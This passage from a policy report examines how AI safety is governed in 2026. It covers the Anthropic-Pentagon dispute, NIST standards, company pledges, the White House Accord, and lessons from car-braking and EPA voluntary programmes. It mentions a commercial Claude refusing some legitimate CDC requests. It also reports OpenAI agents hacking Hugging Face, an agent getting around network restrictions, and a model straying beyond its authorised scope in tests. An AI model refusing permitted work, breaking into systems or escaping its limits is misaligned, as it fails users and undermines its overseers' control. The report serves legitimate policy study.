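In the Anthropic dispute, the government used its purchasing power to oppose safety restrictions. NSPM-11 extends this approach to other agencies and suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many observers see the termination clause as a response to Anthropic.

A reasonable argument supports the Pentagon's position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on. Elected officials are accountable for those uses in a way a software company is not. Safeguards designed for the public can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some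 requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

Anthropic's argument was partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. A contract that permits every lawful use lets the buyer decide whether the model is reliable enough, though the buyer may know much more than the developer about warfare but less about how the model fails.

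Neither disputed use fits neatly within the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could drop its restrictions with little direct loss of protection against the harms the Act covers. The appeals court's reasoning could do more to weaken that protection. The majority worried that, because Anthropic could enforce restrictions through training, a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Developers also use training to make models refuse requests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. To avoid a similar designation, a developer might train fewer refusals into the models it sells to the military. Keeping those models separate would protect ordinary users, but anyone who stole one would have fewer safeguards to remove.

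The Pentagon seems to accept some limits. OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This statement leaves unclear how the limits fit with Hegseth's "any lawful use" order or who would enforce them. Amodei dismissed an earlier version of the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal.

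The government's need for the best models also weakens its bargaining position. The National Security Agency uses Anthropic's Mythos, and Breaking Defense reports that NSPM-11 allows a waiver for it despite the order to end contracts with companies that restrict government use. An administration that wanted stronger safeguards would have the same problem, since agencies would be reluctant to give up a model they depended on if its developer refused a safety test.

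## Do voluntary standards and company pledges change developers' conduct?

Developers that sell nothing to federal agencies can still follow a technical standard or make a public safety pledge. A technical standard is an agreed way to build or test something, such as a procedure for measuring how often a jailbreak gets past a model's refusals. A pledge is a promise to do something, such as run that procedure before every release. Pledges often depend on standards, because a promise to test a model "thoroughly" means little until someone defines a thorough test.

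### How federal bodies support standards

Private organisations write most technical standards in the United States, and federal experts often sit on their committees. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use these standards instead of their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. OMB's Circular A-119 defines voluntary consensus bodies as organisations that open their work to interested parties, balance competing interests, follow due process, hear appeals and reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. The act and the circular apply to federal agencies, not companies, so a company can ignore a consensus standard unless a law or contract makes it binding.

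International standards require consensus and commonly take two or three years to develop, and in that time developers may release several generations of models. NIST therefore also publishes its own guidance, which doesn't need a consensus body's approval.

NIST's best-known guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which groups an organisation's work on AI risk under four headings. "Govern" means deciding who is responsible for risk, "map" means working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing for those harms, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. The framework suits hospitals as well as frontier developers, and NIST has since proposed a version for critical infrastructure. But the framework has no pass mark and NIST doesn't certify anyone, so a developer could follow the process and still release a dangerous model.

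NIST's draft guidance on misuse, from 2024 and 2025, is more relevant to catastrophic risk. It advises developers to predict how someone could misuse a model, protect the weights from theft, measure the risk, and deal with it before release. In January 2026 NIST added draft practices for choosing and running automated benchmark tests and reporting the results. Shared practices would make developers' claims easier to compare, and could narrow disagreements like the one between DeepSeek and CAISI over V4 Pro.

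NIST also tasks CAISI with helping industry develop voluntary standards. In February 2026 the centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. An identity standard could let a website check which agent was making a request and who had authorised it. That would help with ordinary agents, but would probably have done little to stop the Hugging Face breach, because agents that break into a system don't have to present valid credentials.

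### How a voluntary standard gains force

A private customer can write a standard into a contract, just as a federal buyer can. A bank might require its AI supplier to follow NIST's testing practices and sue for breach if the supplier didn't.

An insurer can charge companies less if they follow a standard, or refuse to cover those that don't. Suppose a policy pays up to $500 million, and following the standard would cut the yearly chance of a full claim from 2 percent to 1 percent. Expected claims would fall by $5 million a year, so the insurer could offer a discount of up to that amount. The developer would gain if compliance cost less than the discount. But if the accident would cause $50 billion in damage, the policy would cover only 1 percent of the loss, and the discount wouldn't reflect the benefit of preventing the rest.

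Courts may also use a standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care. A victim can point to a recognised practice that the developer skipped, and a developer can cite having followed one in its defence, but neither argument is conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tug owners didn't supply them either. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Frontier developers therefore can't protect themselves merely by agreeing on a weak standard.

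Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, argues that outside audits would also help courts judge negligence. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful in advance, but that reason is weaker if the damages would exceed the company's total assets.

Legislators can also turn voluntary practice into law. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own published safety framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives some companies a defence if they substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI.

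A pledge can have some legal force even without a new statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and Londono thinks this power could cover companies that break their public safety promises. In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers (The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to demand documents and testimony from executives (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

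This power is limited because the FTC would have to show that a promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. For a first violation, it usually obtains an order, and fines follow only if the company breaks that order. Enforcement could also lead lawyers to recommend vaguer pledges, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a promise to run a specific test by a specific date than a promise to act "as appropriate".

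### What companies did after the 2023 and 2024 pledges

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models could do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company one point for every indicator that its public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

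OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60 percent.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, so a zero may mean that a company took no action or that it didn't disclose what it did. The problem is worst for the protection of model weights, where the average was 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged about 54 percent. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, and some signatories largely don't develop models.

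The overall score also doesn't reflect how much each indicator matters. Seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting and three cover the security of model weights, so a company could leave its weights unprotected and still score 90 percent.

Wang and colleagues blame part of the result on the commitments themselves, which were often vague, made the same demands of companies with very different businesses, and came with no system for monitoring compliance. Their study can't show how much companies would have done without the pledge, and frontier developers already had commercial reasons to test their products and secure their most valuable property.

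The pledge from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 was more demanding. The twenty companies that eventually signed it promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, one of which was Zhipu (now Z.ai), the developer of GLM-5.2.

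Twelve companies worldwide had published frameworks by late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the summit, and the other nine followed afterwards. Those nine frameworks are the best sign that a pledge changed what developers did, although publishing a document takes little effort.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent.

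| Part of the framework | What it should contain | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The maximum acceptable risk, and measurable warning signs | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
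| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |

The study scores written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down, so Anthropic's 34 percent does not measure the share of its risks that it manages. The criteria build on an earlier framework by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, so another team might have chosen different ones. But the details are more worrying than the totals. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most reserved the right to decide later about major steps such as a pause, with phrases like "may consider". An outsider would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise. Some companies had also weakened their frameworks over time without a clear explanation.

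### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies with CAISI testing agreements in May. Microsoft, which has such an agreement, did not sign.

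*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", and at a meeting on 3 December the White House and the companies set dates for putting them in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

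| Layer | What each company promises | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
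| External auditor | Obtain an independent assessment of whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work, receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord addresses a weakness in companies' governance. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit, and governance was the area where companies had the most to gain from copying one another. Like the Seoul pledge, the Accord covers training as well as release. It also includes a specific promise to keep models from hacking other systems, which OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

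The external audit is a limited check because the auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. This resembles the FRONTIER Act's annual audit more than the broader review by the Act's verification organisations. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so six companies could each pass a different audit. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the results.

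The order of the December deadlines adds to this problem, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to settle their minimum standards. An auditor that starts in early January may have little to check a company against. The ten practices that CAISI and two other federal bodies published in October would be a sensible starting point.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They may have had the threat of legislation in mind.

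Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called the voluntary commitments "laughably toothless" in an interview for WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026). She argues that existing laws on deception, hacking and defective products already cover much of what companies promised to prevent. The administration seems to accept part of this argument. According to Baker Botts, in October it set up a Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable. Its leaders include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who justified Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk.

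ABC News reported that, as of 8 November, the administration still had not explained how it would monitor the Accord. The December dates are an improvement because outsiders can ask whether each company has hired an auditor, though they can't yet find out whether the audits lead to safer models.

### Whether developers will stop

None of the Accord's four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop training or hold back a release. From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy did commit it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic had signed and which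 made no exception for competition.

Competition makes such promises expensive. Suppose two developers each have a risky model ready. Releasing it would earn a developer $3 billion, but each release would also impose $2 billion in expected losses on both companies, through lawsuits and lost public trust. If both wait, neither gains or loses anything. If both release, each ends up with

$3 billion − $2 billion − $2 billion = −$1 billion.

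If only one developer releases, it gains $1 billion and the other loses $2 billion. Whatever its competitor does, each developer is $1 billion better off releasing, but both would be better off if both waited than if both released. These invented figures leave out harm to the public. Including it would strengthen the case for waiting but wouldn't change either company's incentives.

A developer could promise to wait if its competitors do. This works if each developer can check what the others are doing, but secret training runs are hard to detect. Conditional promises can also lower standards. Several of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied measure risk relative to competitors, so one careless company could give the others an excuse to be less careful.

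Yet in the summer of 2026 developers stopped some work without being legally required to. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities in its own framework, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that after the Hugging Face attack the company also suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

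In September OpenAI paused further training after an agent got around network restrictions. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

These decisions suggest that developers will sometimes give up revenue or time for safety. The August pause on Astra is particularly good evidence that published frameworks can change conduct, because OpenAI tied the pause to a threshold it had set in advance. OpenAI may have given up more by shelving the release, though it had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier and could keep selling that model.

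Much of this restraint followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies and exposed them to legal claims. A developer that has just broken into another company's systems has a selfish reason to fix its controls. Each company also decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, and the summer pauses lasted only weeks. Anthropic's abandoned promise concerned a much harder case, in which a developer might have to stop for as long as its safeguards were inadequate while others moved ahead. The 2026 pauses are therefore evidence that developers will make short, targeted stops when their own systems are visibly failing, but much weaker evidence that they will stop when the danger is uncertain and a competitor is close behind.

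Developers might find it easier to stop if their competitors did too. Hindustan Times reports that Amodei called in September for the industry to pace the development of new models, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. But an agreement among competitors to delay products could violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition. Sharing a test method carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on a release date.

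Some companies have asked for an antitrust exemption. FTC Chair Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could also protect the leading companies from new competitors. The government could reduce the legal risk without creating a general exemption. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Officials could clear a narrow agreement, such as a shared threshold for pausing a model that escapes its test environment, and refuse anything involving prices or ordinary release dates. Private parties and states could still sue.

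## How well have voluntary programmes and public testing worked in other fields?

Carmakers and chemical companies made voluntary safety promises long before AI developers did, so researchers have had time to measure the results. The best result came from a 2016 promise to fit cars with automatic brakes. Voluntary pollution programmes have a much weaker record, and some of their apparent early success disappeared when economists looked more closely at which companies had joined.

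### The braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. In September 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, challenged the industry to make AEB standard. By March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the US market had agreed. They promised AEB on virtually all vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds by the production year starting in September 2022, and on heavier pickups and vans three years later.

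NHTSA estimated that the pledge would make the brakes standard three years sooner than a rule could. IIHS expected it to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries over those three years, according to NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016). Both organisations had negotiated the pledge, and they made these forecasts before most carmakers had done much to fulfil it.

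NHTSA reported that 73 percent of Audi's vehicles in the 2017 fleet had an automatic emergency braking system that met the pledge, compared with 2 percent of Ford's and none of Porsche's. Three years later, ten companies had passed the 95 percent mark that counted as fulfilment, but five still equipped less than half of their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). All 20 companies had met the target by August 2023. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche went from between 70 and 75 percent to at least 96 percent in the final year, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

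It is hard to tell how much of this the pledge caused, because nearly every carmaker signed it, leaving no group for comparison. AEB was also already spreading, and both IIHS and NHTSA rewarded it in their safety ratings. The heavier vehicles offer a rough comparison, since their deadline was later. In 2023 General Motors had AEB on 98 percent of its lighter vehicles but only 6 percent of those between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds. Ford's figures were 98 and 78 percent. Some heavy trucks may be harder to equip, although Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had already equipped all of theirs. Still, the gap at General Motors is about what one would expect if the company added AEB when each deadline arrived.

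The promise was modest. A car qualified if it slowed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. The tests did not require cars to detect pedestrians. Carmakers attested to their own results, and Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, helped monitor progress.

### What the later mandate added

Congress ordered NHTSA in November 2021 to write a binding rule, and the agency finished it in spring 2024. The rule would require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The deadline for most carmakers was 1 September 2029, seven years after the pledge's first deadline.

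The forecast of a three-year lead is a reasonable guess at what the pledge achieved, though nobody has measured it. Those dates suggest a longer lead, but the 2024 rule requires far more than the pledge did, and NHTSA could probably have finished a weaker rule sooner. The pledge may also have delayed the rule by making it seem less urgent.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* sets out how the agency treated the pledge in its cost-benefit analysis. The baseline was a future in which every new light vehicle had AEB but no performance standard applied. About 90 percent of the vehicles made in 2022 had the system, so the baseline gave voluntary action slightly more credit than it had yet earned. NHTSA then counted only what the rule would add:

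| Effect of the rule, per model year of vehicles | Crashes into a vehicle ahead | Crashes into pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 124 | 238 | 362 |
| Injuries prevented | 21,649 | 2,672 | 24,321 |

The cost was about $354 million a year, of which $282 million was for better software and $72 million for an extra radar on 5 percent of vehicles. NHTSA valued the benefits at $6.2 billion with a 7 percent discount rate and $7.6 billion with a 3 percent rate, or roughly 17 to 22 times the cost.

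If NHTSA had used a world without AEB as its baseline, it would have credited the rule with preventing crashes that carmakers were already avoiding, and counted the cost of equipment they were already installing. A successful pledge therefore reduces the measured benefits of any mandate that follows. In this case the remaining benefits were still large because the pledge had put AEB in cars without making it work at higher speeds. The pledge's tests went up to only 25 mph, and NHTSA notes that the great majority of deaths and injuries occur above that speed.

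Pedestrians account for two thirds of the deaths the rule would prevent. They don't choose the car that hits them, and the carmakers' original promise included nothing specific to protect them.

NHTSA also listed a "no action" alternative in its environmental review, under which carmakers would have kept adding automatic emergency braking voluntarily. The agency couldn't choose it because Congress had already required a rule. Commerce Department officials would be in the same position if the FRONTIER Act became law.

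**The rule is still not in force for carmakers.** The industry's trade group asked NHTSA to reconsider it, won small changes, and sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. This is still a proposed rule, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, although some headlines reported the extension as final. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

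The agency's reason was that AEB technology "has not progressed as much as expected". It fears that carmakers will be unable to sell some vehicles in 2029 because they fail to meet the standard, Land Line's *NHTSA* reports. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that early government tests of 2025 models found weaknesses at high speed and in low light. A safety group quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) called the proposal "an unnecessary delay".

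NHTSA estimates that a year's delay could lead to up to 362 more deaths over the life of that year's cars, though fewer if many models meet the standard early. But the 2024 analysis assumed that most cars would need only new software, and the latest tests suggest that this was optimistic. A mandate's projected benefits can be as uncertain as a pledge's, especially when the rule requires something companies can't yet do reliably.

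### Public ratings for cars

The New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) closely resembles what CAISI would be if it regularly published its test results. NHTSA set up the programme in 1978, began frontal crash tests the next year, and later added side impacts, rollovers and driver-assistance technology, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Cars earn up to five stars. A carmaker can legally sell a model with a poor rating if it meets the separate mandatory standards, but many buyers look at the stars, and carmakers "covet" them, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*.

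NHTSA has two advantages that CAISI lacks with unreleased models. It can buy a car from a dealer and test it without the maker's consent. Federal law has also required new cars to display their ratings on the price label since 2007, so buyers see them when choosing a car. The safety improvements are voluntary, but a small disclosure mandate supports them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) added automatic emergency braking to its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) starting with 2018 models. By the 2022 model year, about 65 percent of new vehicles met the programme's tests for braking behind another vehicle. Two earlier technologies, electronic stability control and rear-view systems, reached only about 70 percent of vehicles while NCAP promoted them. NHTSA concluded that ratings alone leave some vehicles without the technology, and later required both technologies.

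The effect of the ratings must be smaller than these uptake percentages, because some carmakers would have added the equipment anyway. For AEB, carmakers had also signed the pledge, and private testers were encouraging them to install it. There is no comparison group to show what AEB uptake would have been without NCAP.

The three measures asked for different things:

| | 2016 pledge | NCAP | 2024 rule |
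|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a vehicle ahead | Slow by 5 or 10 mph in low-speed tests | Pass NHTSA's published tests | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Included from 2027 models | Brake in daylight and darkness |
| Uptake in 2022 | About 90% had AEB | About 65% met the tests | Not yet due |
| Result of falling short | Bad publicity | No credit in the ratings | The carmaker can't sell the vehicle |

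The 25-point difference between the first two columns suggests that a quarter of new vehicles had some form of AEB that didn't meet a tougher test. An AI developer can likewise have a safety framework, a filter for dangerous requests and an outside auditor and still have weak protection against a skilled attacker, so counting safeguards can be misleading.

Ratings depend on the tester's preparation too. In 2024 NHTSA decided to add four technologies to NCAP, including AEB for pedestrians, starting with 2026 models. The industry complained that the agency hadn't published its pedestrian crash test procedures and that very few vehicles would earn top ratings. NHTSA postponed the changes by a year. The episode is some evidence that ratings affect companies' decisions, since companies that ignored the ratings wouldn't have complained. It also shows that companies can influence the tester instead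 of improving the product.

NHTSA doubted that NCAP would work as well for pedestrians, since the buyer isn't the person at risk. The worry is sensible, but private ratings suggest that it can be overstated. IIHS had included pedestrian detection in its award criteria for several years, and by 2023 a Consumer Reports official said that new cars with AEB typically had it. Buyers who care mostly about their own safety may still want a car with the top award, which can require protection for other people too. These systems didn't necessarily work in the dark, when 77 percent of pedestrian deaths occur. IIHS added a night test for its highest award in 2023.

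### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 highly toxic chemicals. The programme was called 33/50 after its targets, a 33 percent cut by the end of 1992 and a 50 percent cut by 1995, both measured from 1988 levels. Companies joined voluntarily and faced no penalty for missing their goals. Progress was easy to follow because a separate law already required factories to report their releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory.

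Releases fell by half a year ahead of schedule, and the EPA presented the programme as a success. But the count started three years before the programme did. If releases had been falling by 9.4 percent a year since 1988 for unrelated reasons, they would have reached

(1 − 0.094)⁷ ≈ 50 percent of their original level

by 1995 without 33/50 changing anything. That steady decline is hypothetical, but companies did have other reasons to cut pollution. The register had brought some of them bad publicity, and they could see stricter air pollution standards coming. The Clean Air Act also required them to phase out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer.

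Economists therefore compared participants with companies that had stayed out. This removes trends that affect both groups equally, but it introduces another problem, self-selection, because companies decide for themselves whether to join. Suppose participants cut their releases by 40 percent and other companies by 25 percent. The gap of 15 percentage points looks like the effect of the programme. If the participants had already been planning to cut by 35 percent, however, then

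observed gap (15 points) = effect of the programme (5 points) + gap that would have existed anyway (10 points).

A company that is already modernising its factories can join at little cost and receive praise for it. Others may join to gain favour with regulators. Innes and Sam (2008) point out that a company might hope for fewer inspections, even though the EPA said officially that it offered participants no such reward. The bias can also make a programme look worse than it is, if companies with stubborn pollution problems join to improve their image.

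One remedy is to model the decision to join before estimating what joining achieved. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014) does this for a later EPA programme in the metal-finishing industry, and separates the effect of participation from the effect of a threatened regulation. Another remedy is to find an "instrument", something that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect its pollution. Good instruments are rare, so research teams can make different reasonable choices and get different answers.

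In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) estimated that the programme cut chemical companies' releases of the targeted chemicals by about 28 percent between 1991 and 1993, its first years, after adjusting for self-selection. If that result were typical of the whole programme, 33/50 would be among the most successful voluntary programmes on record.

Later studies were less favourable. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals, looked at individual plants, and accounted for how harmful each chemical is. The results varied by industry, and in several industries participation brought no reduction. Some companies had also lowered their reported releases by sending more waste to recyclers, although the EPA had wanted them to create less waste. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can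 Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, found that participants' releases fell, but that the fall continued an earlier trend.

The studies disagree partly about what to count. A total by weight treats a pound of a mildly toxic solvent the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen. A result for chemical companies may not hold for paper mills, and a company's total can improve even if some of its plants got worse. The later studies are more persuasive on the main question because they excluded reductions that the law required and accounted more carefully for the existing trend. The average effect of 33/50 was most likely small and could have been zero, though a real reduction in some industries is quite possible.

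### Responsible Care

A programme run by an industry can do worse. The US chemical industry started Responsible Care in response to a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite it as a programme that companies created to improve their image after a disaster. Members of the main trade association had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and emergency planning, but in its early years the programme required no outside certification and had no serious penalty for members that failed to meet the codes.

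King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the plants of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with those of other chemical companies. Both groups were getting cleaner, but the members' plants were not improving faster, and there was some evidence that they were improving more slowly.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for self-selection more directly. They used the characteristics of a company's other plants as an instrument, because these can influence the company's decision to join Responsible Care but should have little direct effect on pollution at the plant in question. From 1988 to 2001, members' plants released about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable non-members' plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about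 4 percent a year, so the estimated effect of membership was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

This surprising result depends on the instrument. A company's plants share managers, budgets and corporate policies, so its other plants may help predict pollution at this one for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. But King and Lenox used a different method and also found no benefit. One plausible explanation is that membership gave companies a good reputation whether or not they improved, which left them less reason to spend money on improving. The industry later added outside certification, which these studies' data do not cover.

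The White House Accord includes an external auditor, but companies don't have to publish the audit results, so customers and investors may still be unable to tell which signatories are careful.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The braking pledge succeeded under favourable conditions. The technology worked well enough to meet the promise, some companies already sold it widely, and anyone could count the cars that had it. IIHS estimated that warning and braking systems together halved rear-end crashes, so buyers and their insurers gained directly. A promise to hire an auditor or run a known test before release has some of the same features. Researchers disagree about what would be enough to keep a highly capable model under control, so a promise to do that lacks them.

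AI customers also bear less of the potential harm than car buyers do. A driver shares the risk of a rear-end crash, but a company that subscribes to an AI model bears almost none of the expected harm if someone else uses that model to build a biological weapon. The company mostly cares about reliable answers and secure data. Public ratings might still help if one score combined the qualities customers want with protection for everyone else, as the IIHS award does. CAISI would have to build that protection into the score deliberately, since customers wouldn't demand it.

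Car tests are also harder to game than AI tests. A carmaker that trains its system on NHTSA's published pedestrian test will probably make the car better at stopping for pedestrians, though perhaps mostly under test conditions. Training an AI model on published questions may improve only its score.

The biggest difference is how often the harm occurs. From 2016 to 2019 there were about 1.12 million rear-end crashes a year between light vehicles in the United States. A safeguard that prevents half of them produces a visible result within months. For an AI catastrophe, suppose the yearly chance is 1 percent and a voluntary programme cuts it to 0.5 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then

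0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 percent without the programme, and 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95 percent with it.

Ten years without an incident would therefore be almost equally likely whether the programme worked or not. These probabilities are invented, but the difficulty would be much the same for any rare event. Evaluators will have to use more frequent signs of danger, such as how often testers get past a model's safeguards or how often agents break out of a test environment. These substitutes can mislead. Under 33/50, companies could reduce the reported weight of their chemical releases without reducing harm equally, and an AI developer could likewise get better at blocking a standard set of jailbreaks while remaining vulnerable to new ones.

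Evaluating a voluntary programme also requires someone to collect the data. Economists could test the EPA's claims about 33/50 only because the law required participants and non-participants to report the same information to the same register. Participants' reports alone would have shown a large fall in pollution but provided no comparison group. Frontier AI has no federal equivalent, so developers choose which incidents and test results to disclose, and those that stay out of voluntary programmes may disclose the least. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report critical safety incidents would begin to fill that gap, although evaluators would also need common definitions and a record of how widely each model was used.

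Even good data might not show whether a voluntary AI programme works, because there are so few large developers. A study of six signatories cannot detect the modest differences between members and non-members that a study of thousands of chemical plants can. A better design would phase in a safeguard at different times across products or training projects and compare incident rates before and after each change. Developers would have to agree to the schedule in advance, because a company that adopts a safeguard straight after an accident will often see its incident rate fall even if the safeguard has no effect.

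## How would Circular A-4 count the costs and benefits of options that impose no duty?

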